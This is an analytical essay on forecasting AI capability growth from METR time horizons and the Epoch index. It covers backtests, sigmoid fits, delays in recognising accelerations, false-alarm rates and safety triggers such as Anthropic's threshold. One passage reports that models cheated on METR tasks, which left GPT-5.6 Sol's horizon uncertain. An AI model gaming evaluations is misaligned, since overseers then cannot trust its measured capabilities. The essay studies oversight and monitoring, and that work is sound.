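A simpler backtest compares two growth rates directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes (32 to 106) in the January 2026 table from METR (2026). A forecaster could have used the long-run doubling time of seven months, or the four months that Ho and colleagues give for the possible acceleration in 2024 found by Kwa and colleagues. The forecast after d days is

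60 · 2^(d ÷ doubling time in days)

The table compares both forecasts, in minutes, with four later frontier models.

| Model | Days later | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 71 | 80 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 102 | 153 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 146 | 284 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 185 | 430 | 719 |

The faster rate was closer every time. Its typical error, calculated on the log scale, was a factor of 1.5, compared with 2.5 for the slower rate. But it was also always too low. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the measured horizon doubled every 97 days.

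Every forecast in the four rows starts from the same estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rows are not independent successes. If that estimate were 106 minutes, the top of its interval, the forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 would rise to 327 and 760 minutes. The slower forecast would then lie just inside the interval for Opus 4.6, which begins at about 5.3 hours (318 minutes). METR notes that its error bars have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and further for recent models, though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise.

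The last row also mixes two versions of METR's method. The 60-minute reading predates the March 2026 correction, and the 719-minute reading came after it. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If both readings came from before the correction, the seven-month forecast would be too low by a factor of 4.7 and the four-month forecast by a factor of 2. The mismatch makes both forecasts look better than they were, but the four-month forecast was closer either way.

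Other ways of measuring the endpoint also favour the faster rate. On private tasks alone, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 431 minutes, almost exactly the four-month forecast. Adjusting that figure for errors in the task lengths lowers it to 320 minutes, which would make the four-month forecast 34% too high and the seven-month forecast 42% too low. The result does not depend entirely on Claude Opus 4.6. Without it, the best model at the end of February 2026 would have been Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 6.4 hours in the figures Metavert gives. For that date, the seven-month forecast was about 3.3 hours and the four-month forecast about 8.2 hours.

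Still, one successful year with a handful of models is weak evidence that recent-window rates forecast better in general, because a recent rate will naturally do better in a year when growth stays fast. Estimates of the recent rate also varied. The exploratory fit to 2024 models by Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time of about three months, which would have predicted a time horizon of 830 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6.

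The 2024 rate may also have come from an unusually easy part of METR's scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult 228 tasks were for 26 AI models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

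Most frontier models of 2024 had horizons within this range, so their growth rate should have overstated later growth. Yet horizons grew just as fast above 60 minutes. On this reading, the four-month forecast did so well only because underlying progress sped up, so its success was partly luck. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

### A forecast made in advance

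A forecast published beforehand is better evidence than a backtest, because the forecaster can't choose the rate after seeing the result. Ajeya Cotra made one on 14 January 2026 and reviewed it a few weeks later on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

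A four-month doubling time would have implied a time horizon of about 50 hours. On a log scale, Cotra's median was about a fifth of the way from the slow forecast to the fast one. After METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, she judged her forecast much too low and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

Starting from 12 hours, a four-month doubling time gives 78 hours by then and a seven-month one gives 35, so the new guess assumes growth even faster than the recent rate. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, and she had other evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once each, and AI agents had completed some well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

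It may be impossible to score either forecast. Cotra doubted that METR could create enough long tasks, and cheating by models has since made the problem worse. According to Metavert, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. They range from less than half of Cotra's first median to well above her revised guess.

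### Forecasting from just before a break

Ho and colleagues tested their index by extending the trend in frontier capabilities from the start of September 2024, and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's capabilities. They deliberately chose a cutoff just before reasoning models arrived, when extrapolation was likely to fail, and call the choice "in some sense maximally pessimistic". Every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

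Some of the published scores show whether a shorter window would have improved the forecast. GPT-5 reached 2.65 units in August 2025. The forecasts below use only a few earlier models, chosen for illustration, but the last one takes its slope from the full series before the estimated break.

| Basis of the forecast | Units a year | Forecast for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March to June 2024) | 0.48 | 2.36 |
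| The same three and GPT-4 (March 2023 to June 2024) | 0.15 | 1.94 |
| Slope before the break, extended from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.35 | 2.21 |

The shortest window gave the closest forecast, but it contained only three models spanning three and a half months. Adding GPT-4 to that window made its forecast less accurate than the one from the long-run slope, because the extended window mostly covered the slow period of 2023. A recent window can therefore forecast worse than a long one if the recent past was unusual. All three forecasts were too low because none of the windows included a reasoning model.

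A small error on the index can also mean a large error in task length. Under the paper's conversion to time horizons, an estimate 0.2 units too low gives a horizon about half as long as the true one.

### The case for a sigmoid

The opposite worry is that recent growth is about to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026) fits a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it is steepest, falls on 6 June 2025. If the fit is right, growth began to slow after that date.

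The paper judges the fit by its mean squared error in minutes, calculated on the same models used for the fit. The sigmoid's error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The paper acknowledges that this is a much weaker test than a forecast. The sigmoid also has one more parameter than the exponential and was fitted to minimise squared error in minutes, whereas METR fitted the exponential to minimise errors in logarithms.

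Measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 10% error adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 173 minutes on METR's original tasks, but only 0.3 for the first GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes. A curve can therefore score well even if it fits years of earlier data poorly.

The paper's main model multiplies a sigmoid for the base model by a term containing a second sigmoid for reasoning. The first has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. This model had an error of 204, compared with 2,875 for a version that used exponentials instead of sigmoids, which the paper cites as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible. But the exponential version becomes almost identical to a single exponential when its reasoning term is negligible. It could therefore hardly have had a larger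 error than METR's single exponential, at 340, if both fits had minimised the same error. The differences in error thus reflect the fitting methods more than the shape of growth.

Later measurements count strongly against the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 in July, so the curve must have been near 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts its ceiling at roughly 200. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is 719 minutes.

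Part of that gap comes from the change of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the enlarged set, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at about 310 minutes. That is close to the lower end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval, so this model alone is not quite enough to show that horizons exceeded the ceiling. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview is much stronger evidence. Its estimate of 17.4 hours is beyond METR's reliable range, but even the lower end of its interval, 8.5 hours in Metavert's figures, is well above the adjusted ceiling.

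The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only after that. Like the exponential, it underestimated progress in early 2026, but METR's public tracker has no estimates from the period when the two forecasts should diverge.

A sigmoid with a higher ceiling is also possible. As with adoption shares, early data cannot determine the ceiling, because doubling it and moving the midpoint later by one doubling time leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. This is partly why METR does not fit a sigmoid. The uncertainty about the ceiling undermines the paper's June 2025 date, but it also means METR's data can't show how long exponential growth will last.

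Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that growth must end eventually, but not necessarily at the time someone analyses it. The post reproduces a chart on which the next model lies far above the paper's curve, and compares the paper with repeated forecasts that solar deployment would soon level off. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, also thinks the newest reading seems to invalidate a recent argument against exponential progress, but stresses how noisy that reading is. The solar forecasts show that people can predict a slowdown too early, but a collection of failures doesn't show how often that happens.

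For a trend whose causes are unknown, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law, which takes the time a trend has already lasted as the median for how much longer it will last. Dating rapid AI progress from 2019 gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. In general, the chance that a trend of age T ends within the next x years is

x ÷ (T + x)

For a forecast based on a recent growth rate, however, the relevant age is how long that rate has held. If the faster pace began in April 2024, it was two years old in April 2026, and the same rule gives a 50% chance of another change within the next two years. The rule does not give the direction of that change.

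## How long real breaks took to recognise

In simulations, a simple rule detected that the pace had doubled within two to three months. Analysts took much longer to recognise the two real breaks, which they place in spring 2024 and October 2025.

### The break placed in 2024

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues wrote that the seven-month trend "may have accelerated in 2024". The suggestion rested on only about six models, and results from the next models did not settle it. In January 2026, METR described the growth it had measured during 2025 as consistent with the historical trend. Yet on the same tasks, the doubling time was 109 days when measured from 2024 and 196 days when measured from 2019, because the longer window averaged the recent growth with the slower growth before it.

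Epoch AI then fitted a bend to index records up to December 2025, and on 29 January 2026 METR published its estimate of 89 days, based on the enlarged task set. The table gives the delay from two possible dates for the break: April 2024, from Epoch AI's index, and October 2024, from Epoch AI's fit to METR's time horizons.

| Evidence | Published | Months after April 2024 | Months after October 2024 |
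|---|---|---|---|
| First suggestion of an acceleration | March 2025 | 11 | 5 |
| Bend fitted to the index | December 2025 | 20 | 14 |
| Faster trend on more tasks | January 2026 | 21 | 15 |

Nobody knew either break date at the time. The 90% interval for the April date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so the first warning may have come 7 to 24 months after the break. This kind of record also makes recognition look faster than it is, because it can't include breaks that nobody has noticed yet.

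### The break placed in October 2025

In April 2026, Anthropic was still trying several split dates, and its slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. That spring, Todd concluded it was "too early to tell" whether an acceleration had begun.

Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and covered models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

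METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. But Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

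Zinner also describes how Anthropic revised a warning in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two judgements are compatible because only the first concerns a single existing model.

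| Evidence | Published in 2026 | Months after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 | April | 6 |
| AI speedup of "less than a factor of 2" | 14 August | 10 |
| Slope ratio of at least 1.5 | September | 11 |
| Slope ratio of 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 5 November | 13 |
| Threshold declared met | 10 November | 13 |

The August and 10 November rows concern the speedup due to AI, while the other rows concern the overall pace.

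### Where the months went

Most of the delay came from waiting for models. On time horizons, as calculated earlier, a test needs about 15 months to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in doubling time from seven months to four. The Epoch index is less noisy. The interval for its thirteen reasoning records implies a scatter of about 1.2 points, so by the same calculation, a test needs just under nine months to detect the change from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. A test on the index might therefore have found the 2024 break by early 2025, but Ho and colleagues did not publish the underlying method until later that year, and the pace before the break was uncertain.

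Only developers can shorten the gaps between releases. In Epoch AI's list of frontier models, the next non-reasoning model to set a record after Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 was Gemini 1.5 Pro on 24 September.

Evaluation was faster. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its public tracker 15 days after the model came out. Claude Opus 4.5 took about nine weeks to appear in the results for the enlarged task set, because METR was changing the tasks and software at the same time.

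Publication took between one week and several months. METR's report on risks in February and March 2026 came out on 19 May, according to its *Featured Research* page, seven weeks after the period ended. METR published its assessment of Anthropic one week after METR's access ended on 29 October. But the figure of 1.97 described the situation on 15 July, 113 days before readers outside the company first saw it. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so if a change becomes visible at a random time between two reports, the next report comes out one and a half to three months later on average.

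Some forecasters also reacted slowly to evidence that was already public. thezvi was surprised that so many people had not expected METR's November estimate, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its timeline forward by five months and cited METR's findings as its most important new evidence. METR had added unreleased models and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, so the group was also responding to new information.

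### The cost of a late warning

Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four and a planner keeps using the old trend. After d months, the true time horizon exceeds the forecast by a factor of

2^(d/4 − d/7) = 2^(3d/28)

By d months after the break, the true horizon has reached the level that the old trend would have reached after 7d/4 months, so progress is 0.75d months ahead of the plan.

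| Months on the old trend | True horizon divided by forecast | Months ahead of plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 2.3 | 8 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 15 |

The third row applies to anyone who waited for the first suggestion of a break in March 2025, and the fourth to anyone who waited for Epoch AI's fit. Each further month of delay makes the gap about 8% larger and shortens the time left to prepare by about three weeks.

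A planner can limit this loss without detecting the break by forecasting with a doubling time of 5.1 months, which puts the growth rate halfway between the two trends. This forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 after 11 months and 2.1 after 20 if the break is real, and too high by the same factors if there is no break.

For the second break, the equivalent loss is close to a year, because 13 months at 1.9 times the old pace produce almost 12 months more progress than the old trend predicts.

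### The cost of a false alarm

The slope-ratio rule declared an acceleration in 38% of the simulated runs that had none. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pace has changed, and the rule detects 90% of real changes (an assumed figure). Of 100 such situations, 20 contain a real break, and the rule finds 18 of them. It also raises about 30 false alarms in the other 80. The chance that an alarm is real is

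0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 0.37

or 37%. An alarm nearly doubles the probability of a break, but a break is still less likely than not. Without an alarm, the probability drops to 4%.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. It would be 62% at a false-alarm rate of 14%, the lowest in the simulations, but only 29% at a rate of 54%, the highest. The assumed 90% detection rate is also too high for changes close to a doubling, because a threshold of 2 would miss about half of those even with plenty of data. If the rule detected only half of real breaks, 25% of its alarms would be real.

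### What an alarm can justify

Whether 37% is enough depends on the response. Suppose a step brings a benefit b if the break is real and a net cost c if it is not. With probability p of a real break, the step is worth taking if

c ÷ b < p ÷ (1 − p)

| Evidence | Chance of a real break | Highest worthwhile cost, as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 4% | 4% |
| Before testing | 20% | 25% |
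| One alarm | 37% | 59% |
| Alarms from two independent series | 58% | 140% |

Steps that take very little effort, such as running existing tests more often, may be worthwhile even without an alarm. An outside review takes staff time and requires access to confidential data, but a company can end it if the alarm proves false, so it might start one after a single alarm or without any. Anthropic arranged METR's assessment before it had a firm estimate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the process had begun earlier in the year because the company expected progress to keep accelerating.

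If a pause would do as much harm after a false alarm as good after a real break, it is justified only when the probability of a break is above 50%, and a single alarm from this rule does not establish that. A much lower probability might be enough if the pause could prevent a catastrophe. People who agree on the probability of a break can therefore still disagree about a pause because they assign different values to b and c.

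An outside review also has to finish before the models it covers are out of date, whereas more frequent testing is useful at any time. The training dates in The Indian Express suggest that Anthropic may have finished two stronger models during METR's 11-week review. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that new models might come too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

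A pause can prevent harm only if it begins before a company trains or uses the dangerous model. The growth rate alone is not enough to determine that date, which also depends on how capable the models already are and how well the safeguards work.

### Ways to shorten the delay

Data on unreleased models give a longer window after the break. Extending that window from ten months to twelve, with new models arriving at the same rate, cuts the standard error of the new slope by about a quarter. The data can also include models the public would never see, such as Model 2, which was for internal use only.

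But the extra data are useful only if the measure reflects what has improved. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 is only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos Preview, about a month's progress, but scores much higher than Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi suspects that Anthropic trained Model 2 more for research than for general skills. A company that looked only at the overall index could miss the kind of progress most likely to speed up its research.

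Using several series reduces false alarms. If two series each have the 38% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, a break is 58% likely when both raise an alarm. If their false alarms always coincide, the probability stays at 37%, the same as with one series. METR's horizons and the Epoch index fall between these cases because they cover many of the same models and may share measurement problems. Waiting for an alarm from both series also takes longer and, if their errors are independent, detects only 81% of real breaks.

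Research inputs could give earlier warning than model scores, because researchers would have to speed up long before overall progress doubled. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms, so if the growth in training compute doesn't change, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Experiments also need computing power. If labour and computing power contribute equally to new ideas, the rate of new ideas grows only with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that a speedup of about tenfold is needed now.

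On the same simple model, doubling researchers' speed would make algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms and compute contribute equally to progress, the overall pace would rise by about 20%. With seven models a year and as much noise as in METR's data, a test on time horizons would need about three years to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A good measure of researchers' speed could show the doubling much sooner.

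A good measure is hard to find. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold productivity gain in February 2026, so an alarm set at that level would have gone off nine months before METR's estimate. But *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI had sped up by about 1.6 times, which would not have triggered the alarm.

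Records of merged code could also mislead. Anthropic found that the amount of code merged per engineer per day was constant from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code, and rose faster in 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. An alarm triggered by the 2025 rise would have come at about the right time, but possibly for the wrong reason. In its August risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup in capabilities.

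OpenAI has proposed pretraining perplexity as another measure for pacing AI development. Thezvi reported in *AI #196* (26 November 2026) that the company had published the trend for its own models and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. Developers can calculate it for each new base model without designing harder questions. But reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so many of its benefits would not appear in this series. Since reinforcement learning is a leading explanation for the 2024 break, pretraining perplexity might not have shown that break.

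### Triggers fixed in advance

In spring 2026, Todd named several indicators that he planned to check over the next three months. They included Mythos Preview's time horizon at an 80% success rate, whether the next one or two big releases exceeded the ECI trend, and whether the price of renting computing power kept rising. He expected the time horizon to be about six hours if the acceleration was real. Naming indicators before the results arrive makes it harder to select favourable evidence afterwards. However, Todd did not say how many would have to point the same way, so the list could guide a judgement but not trigger an action automatically.

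Anthropic's threshold is the clearest example of a trigger tied to the pace of progress, and the dispute over its August report shows the danger of a sharp cutoff. A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The uncertainty in the estimate was far larger than its distance from 2. If we treat METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution, the overall slope ratio had about a 40% chance of exceeding 2 and a 97% chance of exceeding 1.5. A rule could use such probabilities instead of the point estimate. It might require an outside review once the ratio is more likely than not to exceed 1.5, and stronger measures once it is more likely than not to exceed 2.

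Anthropic's policy also lets it act before a doubling shows up in the data, because the threshold applies once the company comes to "observe or expect" one. Zinner notes that waiting for benchmark trends can make a safety decision lag the research it is meant to govern. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measured slope. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts for future models.

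Under its policy, Anthropic plans to have an "eyes on everything" state for the threshold, in which it records critical AI development activity and uses AI to look for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic alignment assessments, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes do. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, stresses that the company intended to have the main security and monitoring steps in place by the time it reached the threshold. This work takes time, so a trigger that fires only at the threshold would come too late to start it. In the 10 November filing, Anthropic was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

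Triggers that require bigger sacrifices face the objection that one company would make them while its competitors continued. Anthropic's policy includes stronger recommendations for the whole industry, but the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi likewise takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own, but that slowing development would have to be an industry-wide effort. The company also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI. It therefore has a strong commercial reason not to slow down when the measured pace rises, and it decides for itself whether its threshold has been met.

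Outside evaluators with permanent access could reduce both the delay and this conflict of interest, because they would not have to arrange a new investigation after each alarm. McCandlish cited METR's assessment as a good example of why evaluators are useful. An evaluator could still respect his reasons for the redactions by publishing only the slope ratio, its interval and the number of models. These would show a change of pace without revealing how the company achieved it.
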